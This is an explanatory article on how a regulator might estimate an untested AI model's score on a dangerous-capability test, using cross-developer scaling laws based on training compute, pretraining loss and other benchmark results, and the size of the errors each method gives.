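# Predicting one AI model family's benchmark scores from other families' results

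## What does it mean to predict an untested model's scores from other developers' models?

Benchmark prediction means estimating how a language model would score on a test that nobody has run on it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks marked in a fixed way, and for most benchmarks the score is the share of items a model gets right. Running a benchmark requires access to the model, which outsiders often lack when the developer has not released it. Researchers therefore estimate missing scores from other facts, such as how much computation went into training the model or how it did on other tests. In prediction across developers, they use data from other companies' models to learn how those facts relate to scores.

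Such an estimate is most clearly needed when one company's model turns out to be dangerous. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical or biological weapons. A capability trigger is a measured level of capability that would lead to a halt or some other restriction under whatever rule applies. Suppose the trigger is a score of 70% on a test of a dangerous skill, and developer A's model scores 73%. Developer B has a model of about the same age, but nobody has run the test on it. Until someone can, a regulator deciding whether B's model, the rival model, needs the same treatment must rely on an estimate.

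How to make that estimate depends on what the regulator knows about the rival. The regulator may have only a name and a date, or a long list of scores with one missing.

### From computation to a score

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, developers give the model tasks and reward good results. Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

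Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, it is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama-2 7B has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so its pretraining compute was about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The formula leaves out compute used for reinforcement learning.

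Llama-2 comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These make up a model family, meaning models that one developer builds by the same recipe at several sizes. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes that recipe as similar pretraining procedures, data sources and architecture. It puts a base model, which has only been pretrained, in a different family from the version tuned to follow instructions, because the effect of that tuning is hard to predict. So one company can have many families, and its new model may not belong to any of the existing ones.

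A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error or score to its scale. The classic ones concern pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A common form is loss ≈ E + A/s^α + B/t^β, where s is the number of parameters, t is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Adding parameters or training text reduces the loss towards the floor E, by smaller and smaller amounts.

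Benchmark scores need a different shape, since they cannot go above 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a simple reason for the one that most researchers use. When a benchmark is far too hard for a model, the score is about zero. When it is far too easy, the score is about 100%. In between, the score climbs roughly in line with capability, and smoothing the two corners produces an S. They write it as

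score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function. α sets how steeply the score rises with capability, which reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The logit can turn the S-shaped curve of a model family's benchmark scores into a straight line. For a score s, the logit is ln(s/(1 − s)), the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one. At 73%, there are about 2.7 right answers for each wrong one, so the logit is 1. The logit is 0 at 50% and 2 at 88%. These equal steps in logits correspond to gaps of 23 and 15 percentage points, and a further logit would add only 7 more. If every tenfold increase in compute adds one logit to a family's scores, a plot of logit against the logarithm of compute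 is a straight line, which is easy to extend. When the forecast is converted back to a percentage, an error of one logit can mean a miss of more than 20 points near a trigger of 70%, but only 3 points between 95% and 98%.

Scores on multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing, because a model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the questions right. Cai and colleagues add a floor γ, so that score = γ + (1 − γ)σ(η), where η is the part that grows with scale. With γ at 0.25, the midpoint of the curve is at 62.5%. For a model with that score, a forecaster who left out the floor would overestimate η by about half a logit.

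### Three tasks that go by one name

Researchers use the phrase "predicting benchmark scores" for at least three tasks, and low error on one does not guarantee low error on another.

Extending a family's curve means predicting a larger model's score from those of its smaller siblings. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) try to estimate how a 70-billion-parameter model in a family such as Llama 3 would do on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from the scores of the family's smaller models. If A's models scored 50% after 10²⁴ FLOP and 73% after 10²⁵ (invented numbers), the straight line gives 88% at 10²⁶. The recipe stays the same, so the main risk is that the line bends beyond the last tested model. There may also be few points to draw it through. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*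 that open families typically come in only three to five sizes. Cai and colleagues' dataset has 285 models from 170 families, an average of fewer than two per family.

Carrying a curve over to another family is a different matter. Each family has its own line,

logit(score) = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

and the regulator does not know the rival's a or b. Suppose that B's model also took 10²⁵ FLOP and that the two families share the slope b. If B's intercept a is one logit below A's, the rival scores 50% and is well clear of the trigger. If it is one logit above, the rival scores 88%. The compute is identical in both cases. Maia Polo and colleagues borrow a reading of the intercept from economics, where it stands for a producer's efficiency: here, how much skill a family gets from a given amount of compute. They expect it to absorb everything about the family that the law leaves out, such as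 the quality of the data and the tuning after pretraining. Their own method gives all families common slopes and lets the intercepts differ, which means that a single tested member is enough to place a new family's line. They name the need for that one member, in most cases, as the method's main limitation on the predictive side. A regulator with no tested member of B's family has to borrow an intercept from somebody else.

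Filling a gap in a table means predicting a missing score for a model that already exists and has other scores. The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The rival's row has scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but none for the decisive test. Other rows are complete, and they show how scores on the decisive test vary with scores on the ordinary ones. The prediction doesn't need a separate estimate of how efficiently B turns compute into skill, because the ordinary scores already reflect it. Ruan and colleagues work in this setting, which is why Maia Polo and colleagues treat Ruan's results as answers to a different question.

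An honest estimate has to be wider when no member of the family has been tested. Cai and colleagues use simulation to build prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the score of one new model. They draw a plausible set of coefficients for the law, then a plausible efficiency for the family given its tested members, then a score from the scatter around the resulting curve. After many rounds, they cut off the extreme results at both ends. Their example is Alibaba's Qwen 2 family, where models with fewer than 8 billion parameters have scores and a larger one does not. Without those scores, nothing would narrow the second draw, and the efficiency would have to come from the whole spread of families, with both good and poor recipes. The regulator is in this position when applying A's curve to B.

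### What the regulator knows about the rival

Most cases a regulator is likely to meet fall into four types, depending on what the regulator knows about the model. Each type has its own method, though the types can overlap. For example, a company may disclose both compute and a few scores.

If the regulator knows little more than that B finished or released a model in a certain month, it can use a trend over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a capability index, which gives each model a single number estimated from scores on many benchmarks, and lists each model's release date and developer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to capability over time, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compares how well each predicts data kept out of the fit. A regulator could read the value for the month of B's model off such a curve, adjust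 it by B's usual distance from the leaders, and convert the result into a score with the logistic curve above. The conversion works only if enough other models have taken the decisive test to estimate its difficulty and slope.

Predicting from release date is the crudest form of carrying over, because the date stands in for compute, data and method all at once. The choice of trend can also mislead, since Ho and colleagues fit theirs to models that were the best available at release. Their trend therefore describes the leading model in a given month, and B's model may have been far behind. Using B's own past results doesn't remove the problem either if the new model comes from a new training recipe.

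The regulator may know B's training compute, either because B disclosed it or because outsiders worked it out from the model's size and the amount of training text. It can then predict B's score with a regression of score on compute, fitted to the pooled models of many developers. In the simplest version, which Maia Polo and colleagues use as a baseline, every family has the same intercept and slope, so the regulator just puts B's compute into the formula. This again carries a curve over to B, in this case the average family's curve. If the regulator knows the number of parameters and training tokens separately, it can use a finer scaling law. Maia Polo and colleagues include the two as separate variables, so a big model trained on little text and a small one trained on a lot can get different predictions even when their FLOP counts match.

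If smaller models from B's family have already taken the decisive test and their compute is public, the regulator can extend B's own curve and use A's models only as a check. For a secretive developer with one flagship model, this data will usually be missing.

Developers often report pretraining loss as log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.69. Companies long kept these figures private, but in November 2026 OpenAI published them for 13 of its models, all measured on one fixed set of text from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Anthropic responded with its own curve in December.

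Two such curves can't be compared directly. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. The regulator needs every model's loss on the same text, in a unit that does not depend on how the text is split. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies.

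Once the regulator has comparable losses, it can regress scores on loss instead of compute. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov does this for 19 models whose weights anyone can download, predicting Epoch AI's index from the base model's loss, corrected for differences in tokens, and the finished model's release date. Ivanov includes the date because developers keep finding ways to get more out of a base model of a given quality. The regulator still applies a curve from other families, but it has less to guess because B's loss already reflects B's data and pretraining efficiency. The loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which Kaplan stresses has no bearing on it, so the regulator has to assume that B gains about as much from that stage as the developers in the sample do.

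A model on public sale usually has published scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but nobody has run the dangerous-skill test, or nobody has published the result. Researchers can predict the missing score with an observational scaling law, which they fit to many developers' existing models using ordinary scores in place of training compute. Ruan and colleagues compress the ordinary scores into a few measures of capability, then fit a logistic curve from those measures to the harder benchmark. Because this method doesn't use compute, they can include models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has never disclosed. A simpler method is to estimate the untested model's capability index from its ordinary scores and use that index to predict the missing score.

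The regulator still depends on other developers here, though less visibly, because the link between the ordinary scores and the decisive one is estimated from models that have both, and those are mostly other companies' models. If B trained its model heavily on the skill in question, or deliberately kept that skill out, the ordinary scores may look unremarkable even though the missing score would be well above or below the estimate.

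## How well does training compute predict scores across developers?

If the regulator knows only B's training compute, the estimate has to come from a straight line of logit against the logarithm of compute. Even within one family, such a line can't be extrapolated very far. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a backtest in which a similar law, fitted to models trained with less compute, was used to forecast the pass rate of the model trained with the most. The forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. When all the fitted models were further below the target, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

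B has no tested siblings, so the regulator falls back on the pooled regression. Write the line of each family f as logit(score) = a_f + b × x + e, where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and e is the scatter of individual models around the line. The pooled fit replaces all the a_f with a single average, ā. Applied to B, it misses by

(a_B − ā) + e.

The first term is B's training efficiency, which the pooled equation leaves out, so it becomes part of the error. Collecting more models makes ā more precise but doesn't bring B any closer to it.

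It helps to express that term as compute. A tenfold increase in compute raises the logit by b, so an intercept gap of a_B − ā has the same effect as multiplying B's compute by

M = 10^((a_B − ā)/b).

If M is 10, B gets out of 10²⁵ FLOP what the average family gets out of 10²⁶.

Pooling distorts the slope as well. Developers with bigger budgets have usually trained later and with better recipes, so the compute slope in a plain regression includes the effects of both. The fitted slope is about b + cov(a_f, x)/var(x), which is steeper than b whenever larger models have better recipes. Ho and colleagues got a slope about 30% steeper when they fitted all models together than when they fitted within families. The steeper slope is arguably the right one for predicting a typical new model, since a typical bigger model also has a better recipe. It is no longer right when developers improve their recipes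 without using more compute.

### Averages are easier than single tests

In 2020 Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 family to larger models not yet built. David Owen's 2024 study *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* tested such extrapolation on many families together, covering eleven model architectures and five orders of magnitude of training compute. Owen used BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks, and forecast scores one order of magnitude of compute beyond the models used to fit the trend. The forecasts missed by an average of about 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset whose score is an average over many tasks, and by about 18 points on individual BIG-Bench tasks.

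Averaging explains much of the gap, because the unusually high and low scores a model may get on individual tasks cancel out over many tasks. A better training recipe tends to raise scores on most tasks at once, so differences in efficiency cancel much less. The regulator's decisive test covers a narrow skill, so it is closer to a single BIG-Bench task than to the average. If a forecast of 73% missed by 18 points, the real score would be 55% or 91%, either well below or well above the 70% trigger.

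Ho and colleagues describe Owen's result as moderate predictability and repeat the study's warning that forecasting is especially hard before models reach the steep part of the S-curve. If every tested model scores near zero on a dangerous-skill test, very different curves fit the data equally well, and scores start to rise at a different point on each.

### What a tenfold mistake costs

Ho and colleagues avoid the quirks of any single test by regressing the capability number C, which they estimate from many benchmarks at once, on training compute F:

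C = k ln F + b.

In this version, k is the slope and b is the intercept. They estimated k within three generations of Meta's open models, with four models in each, and got 0.18 for the original LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Holding k at the average, 0.168, they calculated b for the other models that had compute estimates and tracked how it rose over time among the most capable ones. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model.

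The intercept rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The uncertainty is very large, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, mostly because three small families provide too little data to estimate k precisely.

The regulator can use k to see what ignorance about B's efficiency costs. Suppose B is ten times as efficient as the regulator assumed, or ten times less. Its estimated capability is then off by

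k × ln 10 = 0.168 × 2.303 ≈ 0.39 units.

Ho and colleagues find that the frontier has been advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the mistake is worth about eight months of progress by the best models. The answer changes somewhat with the family that supplies the slope:

| Source of the slope | k | Shift in capability from a tenfold error | Equivalent frontier progress | Yearly efficiency gain implied by this k |
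|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 units | 6 months | about 20× |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.39 units | 8 months | about 6× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 units | 9 months | about 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 units | 10 months | about 4× |

The last column moves in the opposite direction from the others because when k is small, adding compute raises capability only a little, so better recipes have to account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope, which they can't explain, but they saw no strong reason to drop it.

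A tenfold error may sound like a worst case, but their own data contain one about that size. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and by their estimate it used around five times less training compute. Grok 4's capability is 2.51. Moving down the line by a factor of five takes off 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, so a regulator who borrowed xAI's intercept would have put GPT-5 at 2.24. GPT-5 at its high setting scored 2.65. The miss of 0.41 units corresponds to an elevenfold difference in efficiency, between two leading companies in the same summer. (Both compute figures are estimates from outside, so some of the miss may be theirs.)

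Published rates of efficiency progress vary even more than those in the table. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. This disagreement matters less for predicting a score, since the regulator needs the yearly rise in capability at fixed compute. The central estimate of that rise ranges only from 0.26 to 0.40 units across the three Llama slopes, because a high efficiency rate goes with a low k.

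Other measures of ability give tenfold errors a similar weight:

- On Epoch AI's public capability index, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of ln(compute), which makes about 15 points for a factor of ten.
- On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI finds about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in estimated compute. This holds only above 10²⁴ FLOP, since most smaller models do little better than guessing.
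- METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. A 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, regresses that length on compute and gets about a fivefold increase for every tenfold. A regulator who misjudged B's efficiency by ten could take a model that handles four-hour tasks for one that manages about 50 minutes.

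All of these treat an efficiency gain as the same shift of the line at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this may be wrong because many innovations help little in small training runs and a lot in big ones. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts (a design that activates only part of the model for each token) might save 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and give a fourfold efficiency gain at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they lack the data to test it. If it is real, estimates from B's small models would understate the efficiency of its large ones, so even a regulator with access to those small models could set the intercept too low.

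### How far apart developers are

Estimating how large M is likely to be requires measuring it for many developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Their outcome is the logit of each model's guessing-corrected score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They regress it on log compute, with separate intercepts for three time periods, for ten major developers, and for smaller developers in three size groups. The residual is specific to the individual model.

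Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the logit. When the regression predicts a score of 73% for B, the true score is about 55% if B is ten times less efficient than assumed, and about 86% if it is ten times more efficient.

Relative to a baseline of small developers, Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. The difference between those two developers' intercepts is more than a logit. The estimates are least certain for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies a regulator would worry about most. OpenAI's effect is 0.805 logits with a standard error of 0.692, and one standard error corresponds to a factor of about 7.5 in compute. Anthropic's and xAI's effects are about as uncertain, so the regression can't reliably identify the most efficient of the three.

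Models from the same developer also differ widely in efficiency. Among models from the ten major developers, after removing the effects of compute, period and company, the model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th, a gap of about 1.27 logits. If the spread is roughly symmetric, a model forecast to score 73% would score between about 59% and 84% four times out of five, even if its developer's average efficiency were known exactly. On MATH Level 5, a test of hard competition problems, the corresponding gap in efficiency is 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues think some developers may have targeted mathematics.

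These numbers are consistent with the headline finding, from the same data, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, because compute grew so much over time. The best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2% after about 10^23.9 FLOP, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% after an estimated 10^27.6. That 5,000-fold increase in compute far outweighs a 10-fold or even a 40-fold difference in efficiency. But a regulator comparing A's flagship with B's is comparing two models of about the same age, whose compute may differ by a factor of three. In that case, the difference in efficiency can easily be larger than the difference in compute.

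The regression's overall fit is a poor guide to how well compute predicts scores within a narrow band of flagship models. Compute, period and developer together explain 53% of the variation across all 809 models, with compute contributing about 32 percentage points. But models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Any predictor explains more when it varies that widely, so the same slope would explain far less among flagship models trained with similar amounts of compute.

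The slope is also lower for larger models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' 122 models at the median, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 logits in the smaller half and only 0.47 in the larger. Returns to compute may diminish, but inaccurate compute figures could also explain the difference, because random errors in a predictor flatten the line fitted to it, and the figures are least reliable for the largest closed models.

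### When outsiders have to guess the compute

Leading labs generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. When outsiders can't estimate it from model size and training text, they can use the number of chips and how long the chips ran. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how its staff estimate missing figures for a public database, calls the task challenging and gives each figure a confidence rating. For 16 models, including large proprietary ones, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they describe as subject to substantial uncertainty. They found similar patterns without those models, but that analysis can't be used to check the top end of the frontier result, which consisted of the closed models.

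In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic, one of the secretive developers, used under 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a social media clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Because Anthropic gave only a ceiling and didn't name the models it covers, a regulator still couldn't enter a compute figure for any particular Claude model into a regression.

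The disclosure still affects how to read the regressions. If the compute behind Claude's public scores was lower than outsiders thought, Anthropic's efficiency was higher by the same factor. When outsiders overestimate a developer's compute fivefold every time, the fitted intercept for that developer is too low, but the next overestimate offsets this and the forecast is fine. The forecast becomes wrong if the regulator obtains the true figure for a new model and puts it into the line fitted on guesses. With the slope of 0.79, the forecast falls by about 0.55 logits, so a model that really scores 73% is predicted to score 61%, well below the trigger. To avoid this error, the regulator must also refit the line.

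The same may be true of GPT-4.5. The model-specific part of its score is 1.3 logits lower than Llama 2 70B's, equivalent to a roughly 44-fold reduction in compute. Mertens and colleagues interpret this as GPT-4.5 being inefficient by OpenAI's standards, but the regression cannot distinguish inefficiency from an overestimate of the model's training compute.

Kaplan also argues that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research. Compute would still matter a great deal, but much of it would go into experiments and synthetic data. Kaplan considers pretraining loss a far better guide to capability than the total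 compute used in one run.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that scale drives the frontier. For models released in 2026, Kaplan's account deserves more weight because the 809-model sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded them because they had no data on the compute these models use while reasoning. When they added the ten reasoning models they had set aside, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. Kaplan uses Anthropic's actual figures, but they cover only one company, which has been arguing against relying on compute in regulation.

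The pooled regression worked because compute and recipes improved together, which also partly explains its steep slope. If Kaplan is right, they will no longer do so. When a developer improves its recipe but keeps its compute flat, the regression predicts no gain. Based on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, its predictions would then fall behind actual scores by about 0.3 units a year, or roughly six months of frontier progress.

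The direction of the error depends on which developer's trend line the regulator uses. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, covers remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers but concedes that it can't see their figures. If he is right and Anthropic's model is the one that crosses the trigger, applying Anthropic's intercept to a rival with the same compute would overestimate the rival's score. Using other companies' models to judge an untested Claude would underestimate its score, which is the more dangerous mistake.

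Requiring the rival developer, B, to disclose its exact compute would reduce the regulator's uncertainty only modestly. Suppose B's efficiency is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and the outside estimate of its compute by a factor of three. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of squares on the log scale, so the combined uncertainty is √(1² + 0.48²) ≈ 1.11, or a factor of about 13. Full disclosure would reduce that to a factor of 10. The compute figure becomes valuable once the regulator has tested one of B's models and can set the intercept, but then it can also use B's own curve. Where ordinary benchmark scores exist, Ruan and colleagues found that they predict the missing score better than compute does.

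Compute is still useful for distinguishing models trained with very different amounts of it. A thousandfold difference corresponds to about 2.4 logits on MMLU-Pro, more than most differences in recipe, so a regulator can be fairly confident that a model trained with 10²² FLOP is weaker than one of the same generation trained with 10²⁵. To catch dangerous models, however, the regulator needs to know the best score a developer could plausibly reach at a given compute, rather than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the boundary of scores attainable after post-training from a given pretraining budget. It fits that boundary on earlier generations of models and checks it on later ones.

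The check on later models is essential because the boundary moves over time. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6% on MMLU-Pro after about 10^23.1 FLOP of training. Within about two years, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the compute, 10^21.4 FLOP. A regulator who had drawn the boundary through Flan UL2 would have wrongly concluded that Minitron 4B could not reach that score.

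## Does pretraining loss place a rival's model better than compute does?

Forecasts based on compute err mainly because forecasters don't know how efficiently the rival turned compute into skill. Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem. Developers measure it on the base model after pretraining, so it already reflects the quality of their data and methods.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated using the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The penalty for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 if the probability was 50% and 3.0 if it was 5%. Loss, or log-perplexity, is the average penalty over a whole text, which should be one the model did not train on.

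If B's compute goes ten times as far as A's, B's loss after 10²⁵ FLOP should be about as low as A's would be after 10²⁶. A regression on loss would therefore rank B higher, which a regression on compute can't do. For a capability index C, that regression is

C = h − m × L + r + e,

where L is the loss, h is a constant, m is the number of index points that a unit of loss is worth, r is what the developer adds after pretraining (mostly through reinforcement learning), and e is the scatter of individual models. In the compute regression, a family's intercept combined its pretraining efficiency with r. Loss accounts for the efficiency, but the regulator still has to guess r.

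Predicting from pretraining loss instead of compute usually helps because it removes one of two errors, the one from how strong the base model is for its compute. It doesn't always help, because a developer may make up for a weak base model with heavier reinforcement learning. The two errors then partly cancel in a regression on compute, but the error from reinforcement learning remains in full in a regression on loss.

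The best evidence that loss predicts capability across developers is Ivanov's regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models, which range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Loss and release date together explain 90% of the variation in Epoch AI's capability index. Mertens and colleagues explained only 53% of the variation in MMLU-Pro logits using compute, period and developer, but the comparison isn't fair because Ivanov predicted a smoother quantity for far fewer models and did not try compute on the same 19. The 90% also measures fit to the models used in the regression, and the error could be larger for a new developer's model.

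### OpenAI's figures and the case for loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss series in an article on 22 November 2026, accepting that it would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the article, puts log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the GPT-6 models. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship, and 0.732 for a model OpenAI had not released.

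Pachocki connects these numbers to what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 began to benefit from writing out its reasoning. At around 0.76, OpenAI's researchers saw a model solve a series of hard mathematics problems it had not been specifically trained for, including some they had thought about for years.

Some of Pachocki's arguments for loss suit a regulator well. Loss can keep falling after benchmarks saturate, and it may show a clear trend while scores are still near zero. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a regulator could have a number for B's next model while B is still working on it. Because one base model supports many abilities, a fall in loss may also warn of some that nobody is testing.

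Pachocki's warning is vague, because he expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, goes further and says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who needs to know whether B would pass 70% on a particular test has to use other models' scores to work out how loss relates to performance on that test.

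Pachocki also proposed that developers adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes in the article: loss is hard to compare across companies, it is detached from evaluations that people can act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

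### Models with the same loss and very different abilities

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but a poor basis for a limit, chiefly because large-scale reinforcement learning can raise ability without changing loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss (about 0.904 for the first two and 0.902 for o3), but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but an AECI of only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet share a loss of 0.279 and score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

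To see how far a forecast would have missed, we can draw a line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which OpenAI trained to reason at length. Loss falls by 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 and AECI rises by 10 points, so each 0.01 drop in loss corresponds to a gain of about 3.6 points. The table uses that rate to forecast the OpenAI models' scores, starting from one model whose AECI the regulator knows. The Claude models have equal losses, so the forecast for each is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

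| Model to forecast | Known model | Forecast AECI | Actual AECI | Error | Equivalent frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | GPT-4o | 127 | 142.5 | −15.5 | 13 months |
| o3 | GPT-4o | 127.7 | 149 | −21.3 | 18 months |
| GPT-4.5 | o3 | 158.3 | 137 | +21.3 | 18 months |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 132.9 | −2.9 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 140.5 | −10.5 | 9 months |

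(The errors for o3 and GPT-4.5 match because both equal o3's distance from the same line.) The last column uses a rate of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI found for its public index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The months are rough because the public and internal indices differ somewhat, with o3 at 147 on one and 149 on the other.

On the public index, misjudging a rival's training efficiency by a factor of ten shifts its predicted score by about 15 points. A regulator who predicted o1's score from GPT-4o's score and o1's exact loss would have been off by about as much. For o3, the error is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of more than 25.

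The errors also go in both directions. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss usually sets a lower bound on its abilities but no upper bound. That holds only if the regulator draws the line through models with little reinforcement learning. Starting from o3, which had a lot of it, the regulator would have put GPT-4.5 a year and a half ahead of its actual position. So if A's model crosses the trigger and B's has a lower loss, B's model may still be weaker.

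The gap between loss and ability also extended beyond the few months around the launch of o1. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If that reading is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period, apart from GPT-4.5, came after pretraining, and a regulator relying on loss would have judged GPT-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-4.

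Still, Kaplan chose the cases that are hardest on loss. They straddle the point at which developers began large-scale reinforcement learning, and r changed abruptly there. Anthropic's 2026 models allow a gentler test, using the figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts:

| Claude model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
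| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A least-squares line through the four released models gives about 6.5 points per 0.01 of loss and puts the three internal models at 179.6, 184.2 and 188.1. All three forecasts are too high, but by only 2 to 4 points, or up to about three months of frontier progress. Anthropic presumably trained all seven models in much the same way after pretraining, so r hardly varied. But this method extends one developer's own curve. To do the same for an untested rival, a regulator would need that rival's earlier index values.

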